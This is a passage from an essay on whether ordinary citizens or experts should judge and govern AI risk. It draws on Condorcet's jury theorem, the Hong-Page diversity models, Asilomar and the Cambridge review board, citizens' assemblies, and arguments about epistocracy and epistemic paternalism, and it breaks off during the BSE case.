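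## Can many ordinary people judge better than a few experts?

The average citizen judges most technical questions about AI less accurately than the average expert. The public as a whole could still judge them at least as well, because a group can be much more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Open debate may also make experts more accurate by exposing them to people who don't share their assumptions.

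### Mill on silencing

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong about it. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct themselves, and if it is partly true, they miss the part of the truth that their own view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite. Mill thought that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

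This matters for a field as small as AI safety, where many researchers have read the same books, taken money from the same few funders and worked at the same organisations. Experts who control the public debate could still listen to critics in private, but they would have to choose those critics in advance, and a labour economist or hospital manager they left out couldn't object to a claim she had never seen.

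Mill's argument concerns opinions, so it isn't a reason to publish a method for making a weapon. He also accepted that the law may punish someone who tells an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, though not someone who prints the same thing in a newspaper. And he didn't think everyone judged equally well, since he later proposed extra votes for educated people. Someone can want an open debate because it corrects experts without believing that the public knows better than experts do.

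### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published a stronger argument for large groups in 1785. It applies when people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. It also assumes that the voters are equally accurate, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that none of them influences another (Karge, 2025, *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*). Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability that it is right approaches 100%.

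If 1,001 people vote independently and each is right 51% of the time, about 510 of them vote correctly on average. A majority needs 501, and chance typically moves the total by about 16 votes either way, so the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right about 26% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage.

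By the same theorem, a small group can also do well if its members are accurate enough. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority about 92% of the time, which is more often than the 1,001 citizens but less often than the 10,001.

All of this depends on voters judging independently. Karge uses a standard model of shared error, in which each voter has a certain probability of adopting the answer of an "opinion leader", such as a party, a newspaper or a famous scientist, and otherwise relies on private judgement. The table below applies this model to the simplest case, with two answers, on the assumption that the leader is exactly as accurate as each voter. Following the leader therefore doesn't change any voter's chance of being right.

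| Group | Nobody follows the leader | Each follows 10% of the time | Each follows 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 citizens, each right 51% of the time | 74% | 51% | 51% |
| 10,001 citizens, each right 51% of the time | 98% | 51% | 51% |
| 11 experts, each right 70% of the time | 92% | 91% | 78% |

Citizens lose their whole advantage if they copy a leader even 10% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each citizen votes correctly with a probability of only 0.9 × 51%, or about 46%, and a majority of a thousand such citizens will almost certainly be wrong. The electorate is then no more accurate than the leader. Experts can tolerate more imitation because each is more likely to be right to begin with, but if they copy the leader 40% of the time, they too lose most of what they gained by voting.

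Independence can also be worth more than skill. In one of Karge's examples, voters follow the leader 20% of the time and are 50 percentage points more likely to choose the right option than any wrong one. By his formula, having them follow the leader only about 15% of the time would improve the group's guaranteed accuracy as much as raising their 50-point advantage to 60. A committee of AI safety researchers might therefore gain more from adding a competent outsider than from adding another excellent researcher who trained with the others.

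The theorem fits AI risk badly. Few citizens have direct experience of dangerous AI, so they depend on the same news about the same incidents, and many adopt a party's position. Voters who follow opposing parties make opposite errors that partly cancel, but errors in the news both sides read don't cancel. Experts also share assumptions. The conclusion also depends on whether the average citizen's accuracy on extinction is above or below 50%, which nobody knows. In the polls that Hendrix compares, at least 55% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Suppose 1,000 independent respondents split 550 to 450 on a question whose two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If each respondent was right 51% of the time, the majority would have about a 98% probability of being right. If each was right 49% of the time, the majority would have about a 98% probability of being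 wrong. Whether AI should slow down is also partly a question of values, and to that extent it has no right answer.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Voters in Condorcet's theorem don't talk to one another. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page instead modelled people who solve a problem together and concluded that a random group could outperform a group of the best individuals.

Hong and Page simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value. Each solver follows a fixed rule. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) gives the example of a solver that checks the point 1 place ahead, then 11, then 4, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and repeats until it is stuck. Another solver then starts where the first one stopped. With three different steps of up to 20 places,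 there are 6,840 possible rules. Hong and Page found that ten solvers picked at random usually did better together than the ten with the best individual scores, because the best ones tended to use similar rules and so got stuck in the same places.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example of a problem with four solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One solver, here called Anna, can get from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.75 to 1, but cannot improve on 0.5. Another, here called Ben, can only get from 0.5 to 0.75. Averaged over all four starting points, Anna reaches 0.75 and Ben about 0.69, so Anna is the better solver. But two Annas who start from the worst solution get stuck at 0.5, while Anna and Ben together reach 1.

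Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, based an argument for democracy on this result. In passages that Romaniega quotes, she argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can pick the right experts beforehand. She adds that including everyone on equal terms brings in the widest range of ways of thinking, and that where the theorem's conditions hold, a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins".

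In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem behind this claim is trivial. Hong and Page assume that no solver always succeeds alone, that all the solvers together always succeed, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. With six kinds of solver, a random group of 50 will almost certainly include every kind, while the "best" 50 out of 10,000 random draws will all be copies of the top solver. Unlike these copies, 50 people as able as Einstein would divide up the work and wouldn't all get stuck on the same step. The theorem therefore compares the entire pool with one of its members, and it has no bearing on whether to hire the 20 best applicants or 20 random ones.

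Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but she disputed the explanation. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by how much their rules differed, position by position. When Thompson put together groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median random group, so diversity in that sense can't be what helped. She noted that one could equally call the score "hostility" and conclude that teams should hate each other. Later work by Hankins and colleagues partly answers her objection. According to them, groups benefit mostly from coverage, meaning the number of different steps they have available. Thompson had used Hong and Page's own measure, which also counts the order of the steps.

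Romaniega went further and proved an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions he considers at least as plausible. He argues that the result depends on the assumptions, and he doesn't claim that we can learn anything about society from his theorem either.

Later models support a narrower but useful claim, that the best group depends on the problem and on how its members search. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, varied how random the landscape was. Hong and Page's values were completely random, so a high point gave no hint about its neighbours and skill on one problem didn't carry over to the next. Random groups did best there. When neighbouring points had similar values, solvers could learn something general, and experts did better and often beat random groups. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and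 Democracy*, looked for the best mixture in groups of up to nine. On all but the least predictable problems, groups of about half experts and half random members did best when everyone searched at once. When members took turns, the best groups were nearly all experts but still included an outsider.

The models support opening up a discussion among experts, particularly about a problem that nobody understands well, but they give little support to replacing the experts. AI risk may be such a problem, but it breaks another of Hong and Page's assumptions, that everyone recognises a better solution as soon as someone proposes it. Ben can help Anna only because Anna sees that 0.75 is more than 0.5. Months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed few minds. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where a correct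 answer is hard to demonstrate. An outsider who spots a flaw in a safety test can usually show it to the experts, but one who has a better sense of the odds of extinction can't show them that it is better.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

In the 1970s, scientists and ordinary citizens examined the same technology within two years of each other. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. After the voluntary halt of 1974, about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. Reporters could attend if they agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

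The organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, although both had helped make the research controversial. The participants decided that most experiments could resume under precautions that matched their estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. They also decided that scientists should put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

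That summer Harvard planned a new laboratory for this work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard scientists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council stopped the riskier experiments for several months, and the city appointed a review board of residents who didn't work in the field. They included a nun, a structural engineer and a businessman who sold heating oil. The board met for about 100 hours and heard scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines and some rules the board added, such as monitoring for escaped organisms and involving the community in oversight. The council made the recommendations law the next month.

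The citizens therefore reached nearly the same conclusion on safety as the scientists, and added precautions. The scientists at Asilomar had not offered them a say in whether the people exposed to a risk were willing to bear it, but the citizens claimed one.

Many scientists still regard Asilomar as a model of responsible restraint, and the Future of Life Institute held a conference there in 2017 to draw up principles for AI. Critics say that the biologists decided which dangers counted before anyone else could speak, and that the questions they left out arose again decades later with gene editing. Many people see the Cambridge board as good evidence that laypeople can master a technical dispute. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and some people credit its early, clear rules.

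Both decisions look better because the research turned out to be much safer than people had feared. The federal government began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. A board that had approved everything without reading the evidence would have the same safety record. The case therefore shows that citizens can understand such evidence and reach a moderate decision, but we can't tell from it whether they would have caught a real danger that scientists had missed. The Cambridge council could also stop the experiments in question while the board studied them, which nobody can do with AI.

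### Assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

A citizens' assembly works much like the Cambridge board, except that its members are chosen by lot. A deliberative poll is designed to measure how discussion changes opinion. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

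Discussing policy together can change people's opinions a lot. In 2019 just over 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The organisers also surveyed a control group to separate the effect of the event from that of the news. The voters didn't discuss AI, but the results suggest that partisan opinions formed from headlines, like many of those on AI's pace, may be less fixed than they appear in polls, though the changes don't show that opinions became more accurate.

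Deliberative exercises on AI have mostly asked how companies and public services should use it. In 2019, two 18-person citizens' juries in Britain each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, but valued explanations at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. This distinction is sensible, and a survey that asked only whether people want explainable AI would have missed it.

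Companies have run larger exercises. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes an online deliberation on harassment in virtual reality that Meta held in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Meta then held two on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. In the 2023 deliberation, majorities in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. In some areas, its answers were less biased than those of the model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

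Taiwan has connected public deliberation to legislation. Audrey Tang began holding online forums on AI with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, according to TIME's *Audrey Tang*. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people to match the population. They met over the internet in groups of about ten to discuss online deception, including AI-generated scams, and a law on fraudulent advertising followed that year. The organisers could match volunteers to the country by age or region, but people who answer such a message are probably more interested in the subject than people who ignore it.

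None of these exercises asked how much risk of extinction is acceptable. The forum post *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* makes a good case that assemblies suit this kind of question, because it requires people to weigh what they value rather than diagnose a technical incident. Drawing on experience of running assemblies, newDemocracy's *Group Diversity Trumps Individual Ability* similarly argues that a cross-section of the population is well placed to set priorities, while very specific problems may need experts. But experts can't give an assembly an agreed estimate of the risk from AI. Members who heard from both groups in the adversarial collaboration would have to decide what to do about a danger that one group put at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Legislators face the same disagreement, though, and have less time to study it.

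### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In their September 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang start from the problem that companies and governments can't simply agree to slow down. They compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter will take the hare if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag represents AI development slow enough to make safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

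An invented example shows why doubt is so damaging. If a share of the stag is worth three hares, a hunter should stay only if the chance that everyone else stays is above a third. With five other hunters who are each 80% likely to stay, that chance is about 33%, just below the threshold. If each is 90% likely to stay, it is 59%. A modest gain in trust can therefore change what everyone does, without a world government to compel them.

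Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but the companies engage those evaluators and set the thresholds they apply, so the evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be an independent assembly that represents the diversity of humanity.

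Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*. There are also some existing citizens' assemblies to build on. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* counts more than 200 climate assemblies and describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others.

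In August 2026 Landemore conceded that there might not be enough time for a full in-person process, and proposed a three-stage one. AI models would first consult people worldwide and produce a draft within months. Participants would then revise the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could approve the revised draft or replace it. The final text would bind governments only through their reputations, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does.

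An assembly could plausibly give a slowdown legitimacy that company heads can't. It seems less able to provide verification, since its members can't inspect a model and would have to rely on evaluators' reports. Members from authoritarian countries may also not feel free to contradict their governments, which would make the assembly less credible to everyone else.

### Who briefs the participants?

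People who know little about a subject depend on whoever explains it to them. The jury theorem assumes that members judge independently, but when they all rely on the same briefing, a mistake in it won't average out however many people attend. Organisers can also steer the result without lying, by choosing the witnesses, presenting one side last, or telling members that 3% is "a small chance".

They can also choose the question, as the organisers did at Asilomar. Meta's forums on generative AI covered topics such as transparency and data retention, and a company is unlikely to ask a forum whether it should stop building its next model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about random selection and deliberation have inspired AI companies to fund research on AI and democracy. The funding gives the companies some influence over what researchers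 study, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

AI models that summarise people's views add another source of shared error. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and they tended to narrow the range of moral views. She suggests using several models in dialogue, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but a handful of companies would still control all of them.

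The usual safeguards are procedural. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* follows principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which a team independent of the sponsor runs the assembly, the organisers publish the materials, and members hear a range of evidence and can ask for more. Deliberative polls also have advisers from opposing camps check the briefing. Democracy Journal's review of Landemore's latest book describes the ideal as experts "on tap" and not "on top". It also recounts how 185 randomly selected French citizens dealt with end-of-life care, where medical knowledge and moral judgement are hard to separate.

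For AI risk, the advisers would have to include people who think extinction very unlikely, people who expect it, and some with no ties to AI companies or safety funders. Organisers could also test whether advisers steer the result by giving two assemblies the same question and having a rival team brief each one. If both assemblies reached the same conclusion, the briefings probably weren't responsible for it, and if they didn't, the public would at least learn how much the outcome depends on who gives the briefing.

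This objection is a weak argument for expert control, which would put the whole public in the position of an assembly with a single team of briefers, no opposing advisers and no right to call witnesses. It is a stronger argument for ordinary open debate, where nobody has to trust an organiser.

Even a fair assembly can be a waste of time if nobody acts on its advice. Cambridge's council turned its board's advice into law within about a month. But when OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to find ways of collecting the public's views on AI, the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support, according to Landemore, who advised it. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

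## Do experts have a right to decide what the public hears?

Even if experts judge AI risk more accurately than the public and could succeed in controlling the debate, it could still be wrong for them to do so. The expected-value model included a fixed moral penalty for this, but didn't specify what would make control wrong.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* uses the word "epistocracy" for rule by the people who know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the standard argument for it, which is that political questions have true answers, that only a few people know them, and that those people should therefore rule. Many democrats deny the first or second claim. The philosopher David Estlund thinks neither denial settles the matter, and objects instead to the inference that people should rule because they know the answers.

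Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares politics with medicine. It makes sense to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to anyone's political authority. The expert may be correct, Estlund writes, but "what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy.

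Estlund's own test is whether everyone with a "qualified" point of view could accept the reason for giving someone power. Objections from people who are crazy or vicious don't count, but objections from people who are merely mistaken sometimes do. Even if the Pope has a direct line to God, atheists can reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine doesn't justify coercing them. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of Estlund's exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, applies the test to the idea of giving economists or graduates extra votes. Some citizens could reasonably doubt that this would lead to better decisions, and Estlund thinks that is enough to reject the proposal, even if they are wrong.

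A voter who doubts safety researchers is in a similar position. She can point out that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and that many of the people warning her work for AI companies or safety charities. She may be wrong to distrust them, but she isn't crazy or vicious.

Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better reason than "because there are more of us". Estlund grants in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. He compares a democratic decision to a jury's verdict. A jailer shouldn't release a convict just because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake, since trials tend to reach the right verdict and everyone can see why. Tossing a coin would be just as fair, but nobody would be obliged to respect the result. On this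 view, democracy has to make better decisions than a coin toss would, but not better ones than experts would.

A defender of control could argue that a vote has authority partly because voters tend to decide well, so if managing the debate helps them decide better, it gives the vote more authority. But people with qualified points of view would also have to accept the management, and they can't accept something they don't know about.

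The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers experts a more promising argument. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that Raz considers an authority legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, as long as they can judge its record for themselves. AI experts have a record on the pace of progress, which might justify some deference on that question, but they have no record on extinction.

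### Equality that people can see

Estlund's objection depends on reasonable doubts about the experts, but an argument by Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, would apply even if nobody doubted them. Unlike Landemore's defence of democracy, Christiano's argument also doesn't require many people to judge better than a few.

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and the common good. He argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each can see, which he calls public equality. When members disagree about a law, society can do this by giving each an equal say. Part of the reason, according to *The Constitution of Equality*, is that everyone is fallible and biased in thinking about their own interests and about justice. An engineer with shares in an AI company may sincerely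 conclude that rapid progress is best for everyone, including people whose jobs she has never thought much about.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), an extract from a book by the philosopher Jason Brennan, quotes a blunter version from Christiano, who writes that by disregarding a democratic law he would be treating himself "like a god or the others like children". Experts who keep evidence from adults for fear they will misread it are doing what parents often do with children. They can do this without feeling superior, because they may only think they are better informed. But the inequality remains, and if the control is secret, the public can't see how the experts are treating them.

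Christiano thinks a majority vote has no authority when it clearly violates someone's basic democratic or liberal rights, and that a court may be justified in striking it down. He keeps these limits narrow, and they wouldn't cover a policy just because AI researchers thought it reckless. Someone could argue that exposing people to a risk of extinction violates their rights, but that complaint would apply to the companies creating the risk at least as much as to the voters who let them.

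He also thinks an equal say is particularly suitable where people have roughly equal stakes. Their stakes in avoiding extinction are close to equal, because everyone would die. Their stakes in how fast to develop AI are less equal, because they stand to gain different things from it.

### Where the value judgements are

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slower pace would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, but new medicines that would save a million people a year would arrive five years later. With about eight billion people alive, the slower pace would save 4 million of them on average, but 5 million would die because of the delay. Someone who counts only people now living, and counts them equally, should choose the faster pace. Someone who also cares about the generations who would never be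 born after an extinction will probably choose the slower one. If the slower pace reduced the risk by two percentage points, it would save 160 million living people on average, and both should choose it, though a patient who will die without one of the medicines might still disagree.

A safety researcher may be the best person to estimate the 0.05. That expertise gives her no special standing to decide how much risk to accept, whose benefit counts, or who should bear the loss. Moral philosophers have studied such questions for longer but haven't agreed on the answers.

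Values also affect statements that sound purely technical. Suppose a company employee tests a new model and thinks there is a 20% chance it is dangerous. If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should call the model dangerous whenever the chance is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should do so only above 50%. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. She can avoid much of it by publishing the 20% estimate and letting other people choose the threshold, but an expert who controls the message chooses the threshold for them.

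Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, thinks the problem starts earlier, with the choice of questions. In a 2021 interview quoted in an article in The Conversation, she said that unless societies ask "the right questions, the ones people care about", they won't get the right answers, whatever the science shows. The University of Wisconsin researchers who wrote the article give Asilomar as an example. They think that with wider participation the agenda would probably have included cost and access, and that recent gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease might then have been affordable. The effect on affordability seems doubtful, because the conference took place decades before the treatments were priced.

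The general point is more convincing. Safety researchers who had the debate to themselves might work out how to keep AI under control and never ask who should own it, or what people should live on if it takes their jobs. In a 2022 survey of almost 2,200 AI researchers by the same Wisconsin group, 90.3% predicted that AI would have unintended consequences. But Jasanoff's argument doesn't show that the public would ask the most important questions. People who are angry about data centres could just as easily overlook the risk of extinction. Her argument is a reason not to let any one group set the agenda, but experts could still take the lead in answering the technical questions.

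### A right to competent decisions

Brennan also appeals to rights, but he uses them against democracy. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that it is wrong to force someone to live under the decisions of incompetent voters, just as it is wrong to force her to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon.

Brennan asks readers to imagine a jury that ignores the evidence, one that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. None of these verdicts has any authority, even if the defendant is guilty or most other juries do better. Brennan derives the competence principle from such cases: when a group imposes a high-stakes decision on others by force, its members must be competent and decide competently. He thinks most electorates fail this standard, and considers limiting the vote to people who pass an exam.

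Brennan denies that this commits the expert/boss fallacy. He claims only that incompetence can disqualify people from having power, not that knowledge entitles anyone to it. He thinks letting everyone vote is more unjust than requiring an exam, though he concedes that an exam would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people would disagree about its content and might suspect those who passed of sharing some hidden bias.

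Brennan's principle disqualifies people without appointing anyone in their place. A parent who expects AI to kill her children might understandably resent leaving their future to voters who have never thought about the technology, but the principle can't put safety researchers in charge of what she and those voters hear. It also applies to anyone who tries to manage the debate, and knowing how AI works doesn't make someone competent at that.

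Brennan's exam would also be a public law. People who failed it would know they had lost their vote and could campaign to get it back. In a secretly managed debate, people keep their votes but unknowingly lose some of the information they need to vote well. Experts who withhold evidence could therefore create the ignorant electorate that Brennan objects to, unless the evidence would have made people's judgement worse.

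### What judges keep from juries

Courts assume that some evidence makes people's judgement worse. *Rule 403* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. For example, a judge might keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors because they would give it too much weight.

In a 1991 paper, Goldman used such rules to defend what he called epistemic paternalism. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, define this in the usual way, as interfering with people's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Pritchard, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value*, describes Goldman's paper as really the only substantive discussion of the subject in its field. Bernal and Axtell note that Goldman himself had serious concerns about who does the controlling,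 how far it extends, and what rights citizens have.

*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) explains why people can't just correct their own biases. Most of us overestimate how well we reason, so we see why other people need help but not why we do. *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology* (Pang, 2024) explains Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions for interfering. Under the burden-of-proof condition, there must be evidence that the interference is very likely to make people's beliefs more accurate. Under the alignment condition, the epistemic reasons for it must not conflict with moral ones. On Pang's account, leaving a defendant's criminal record out of a trial meets both conditions, because it makes a correct verdict more likely and protects the defendant from an unjust one.

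The public debate about AI risk lacks nearly everything that makes this arrangement tolerable in court:

| | Criminal trial | Debate about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who withholds evidence | A judge with no stake in the verdict | Researchers, companies or funders with views about the outcome |
| Rules | Published in advance | None that the participants have agreed on |
| Who can object | Lawyers on both sides, who usually know what the jury isn't hearing | Only people who happen to find out |
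| Appeal | To a higher court | None |
| Extent | One case, after which jurors can read what they like | Many questions, for years |

Jurors have also accepted their role. Bernal and Axtell point out that people who take on such a role accept that some information could bias them and agree to let others withhold it. Citizens have made no such agreement about AI. A panel of academics who take no money from companies or safety charities could be more impartial than most participants in today's debate, but it would still have to decide which experts were misleading people about extinction.

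Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions are also hard to meet. To satisfy the burden of proof, experts would need evidence that people judge AI risk more accurately when they hear less about it. Researchers could test this for questions about what AI can do now, but not for extinction. Control could easily fail the alignment condition too. If a company hid an incident so that people wouldn't overrate the danger, the public's estimates might improve, but people would lose the chance to protect themselves from the next incident. Experts are prone to overconfidence too, and each group will find it easier to see why other groups need correcting than why it does.

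Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, doubts that making people's beliefs more accurate can justify interfering with them. If accuracy matters because it improves people's lives, the interference is ordinary paternalism and needs the same defence. If accuracy matters for its own sake, it is hard to see why it should outweigh people's right to decide such things for themselves. Someone defending expert control of the AI risk debate would have to rely on the first reason, since the aim is to save lives.

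Much of what defenders of control want isn't epistemic paternalism. A researcher who hides her doubts about extinction to win support for a pause makes people's beliefs less accurate, so Goldman's argument about juries doesn't apply to her, even if her motives are good.

### Replies on the experts' behalf

Experts who influence a debate can reasonably say they aren't ruling, because citizens still vote and can reject experts' arguments without being punished. This defence is less convincing when experts control the debate. In *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Keith Harris calls the ability to control the flow of evidence "a substantial sort of power". He calls it epistemic domination when one side has this ability and the other doesn't, even if nobody uses it. If most voters would reject a policy after reading a certain report, whoever withholds the report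 has decided the matter without standing for election. People with many other sources of information are harder to dominate in this way, but they are also harder to control. Experts therefore can't argue that their control is too weak to count as power if they also claim it is strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Experts are also citizens with a right to free speech, which Christiano includes among the rights that public equality requires. They may therefore influence the debate like anyone else, by warning people, campaigning, choosing what to emphasise and turning down interviews. Free speech gives them no right to stop others from speaking. It allows people to keep their opinions to themselves, but it doesn't entitle a company to hide a danger it has created, such as a river its factory has poisoned.

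Some people point out that every debate has gatekeepers. Editors reject articles, and Pang notes that even someone who rounds the time to the nearest quarter of an hour is choosing what to tell. Harris thinks some epistemic domination is "all but inevitable", because researchers effectively control much of the public's evidence about their fields. Experts can be excused for selection that nobody can avoid, which is mostly influence, but not for agreeing among themselves to select more. An article that one editor rejects can appear elsewhere, unless the other editors have promised to reject it too.

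The most serious reply is that many of the people who would die have no vote. Brennan similarly argues that in any election, a careless majority imposes its choice on children and resident foreigners. The problem is much larger with AI, because Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but their voters have more influence over the leading American AI companies than any other country's voters. Rost mentions researchers who argue that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition.

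Concern for people without a vote could justify overriding voters, so it could justify controlling the debate as well as influencing it. But it doesn't explain why experts should be the ones to do so. People in Lagos, for example, didn't elect the safety researchers in San Francisco. The same concern could equally support a global assembly, or constitutional limits on the risks any majority may take. It supports control most strongly in an emergency. If a single lie would prevent an imminent catastrophe, few people would insist on the public's right to the truth. In a debate that lasts for years, there is time to ask the people whose lives are at stake, and experts would have to keep deceiving them throughout.

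### Do people want a say?

In a 2020 survey by Wisconsin researchers, 64.6% of US adults thought the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. Only 27.8% agreed that scientists should be able to do their research without consulting the public.

Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The pollsters worked for a new organisation that Alex Bores had launched. Billionaires are unpopular, and voters might have answered differently if the alternative had been independent scientists. AI also came last among the 13 issues they said they cared about, so some may want a say without being very keen to use it.

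Polls like these can show that people want a say, but not that they are entitled to one. People might want a say in whom their neighbour marries, for example, without having any right to it. On Christiano's account, citizens have a claim to a vote on AI because they have to live under the result, so a citizen who finds AI boring has as good a claim as one who goes on marches about it.

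## What happens to trust when the public sees experts managing a debate?

People who can't check a claim about AI have to judge whoever is making it. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) divides this judgement into whether the person is competent and whether she means well by the people listening. A layperson can partly judge competence from credentials, but can only infer good intentions from signs such as whether she admits doubts, ever says anything that hurts her own side, and says the same things in private.

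### How one discovery weakens later warnings

When the public sees experts managing a debate, an expert's confidence becomes a less reliable sign that she is right, because someone who chooses her words for their effect may sound just as sure when she is wrong.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. A frank expert would warn him 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't, so a warning from her raises his estimate to 50%. An expert who manages the debate thinks the public needs a fright, and warns 90% of the time in either case. Her warning tells him nothing. Usually he can't be sure which kind of expert he is listening to, and the effect of a warning depends on how suspicious he is:

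| Chance, in his view, that the expert is managing the debate | His estimate of the danger after she warns him |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 10% |

Suppose the listener starts with a 10% suspicion that the expert is managing the debate. He then reads leaked emails in which she and her colleagues agree on what to say publicly, and he thinks a managing expert is nine times as likely to write such emails as a frank one. His suspicion rises to 50%, and her next warning raises his belief in the danger only from 10% to 17%, even if she is sincere. Reassurances also become less convincing when people suspect an expert of trying to calm them down. The listener may trust other experts less too, since he can reasonably wonder whether they write similar emails.

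Many researchers expect the damage to trust to last. James and Marks describe the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people need many good experiences to decide someone is trustworthy but only a few bad ones to change their minds, partly because bad news gets more attention and seems more credible.

### British beef

In November 1986 BSE, or "mad cow disease", turned up in British cattle. Officials hoped it would behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that doesn't infect people. That became harder to believe in 1990, when a cat caught it, but ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef", which he later regretted, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000). On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had a new form of the fatal brain disease CJD and had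 probably caught it from cattle.

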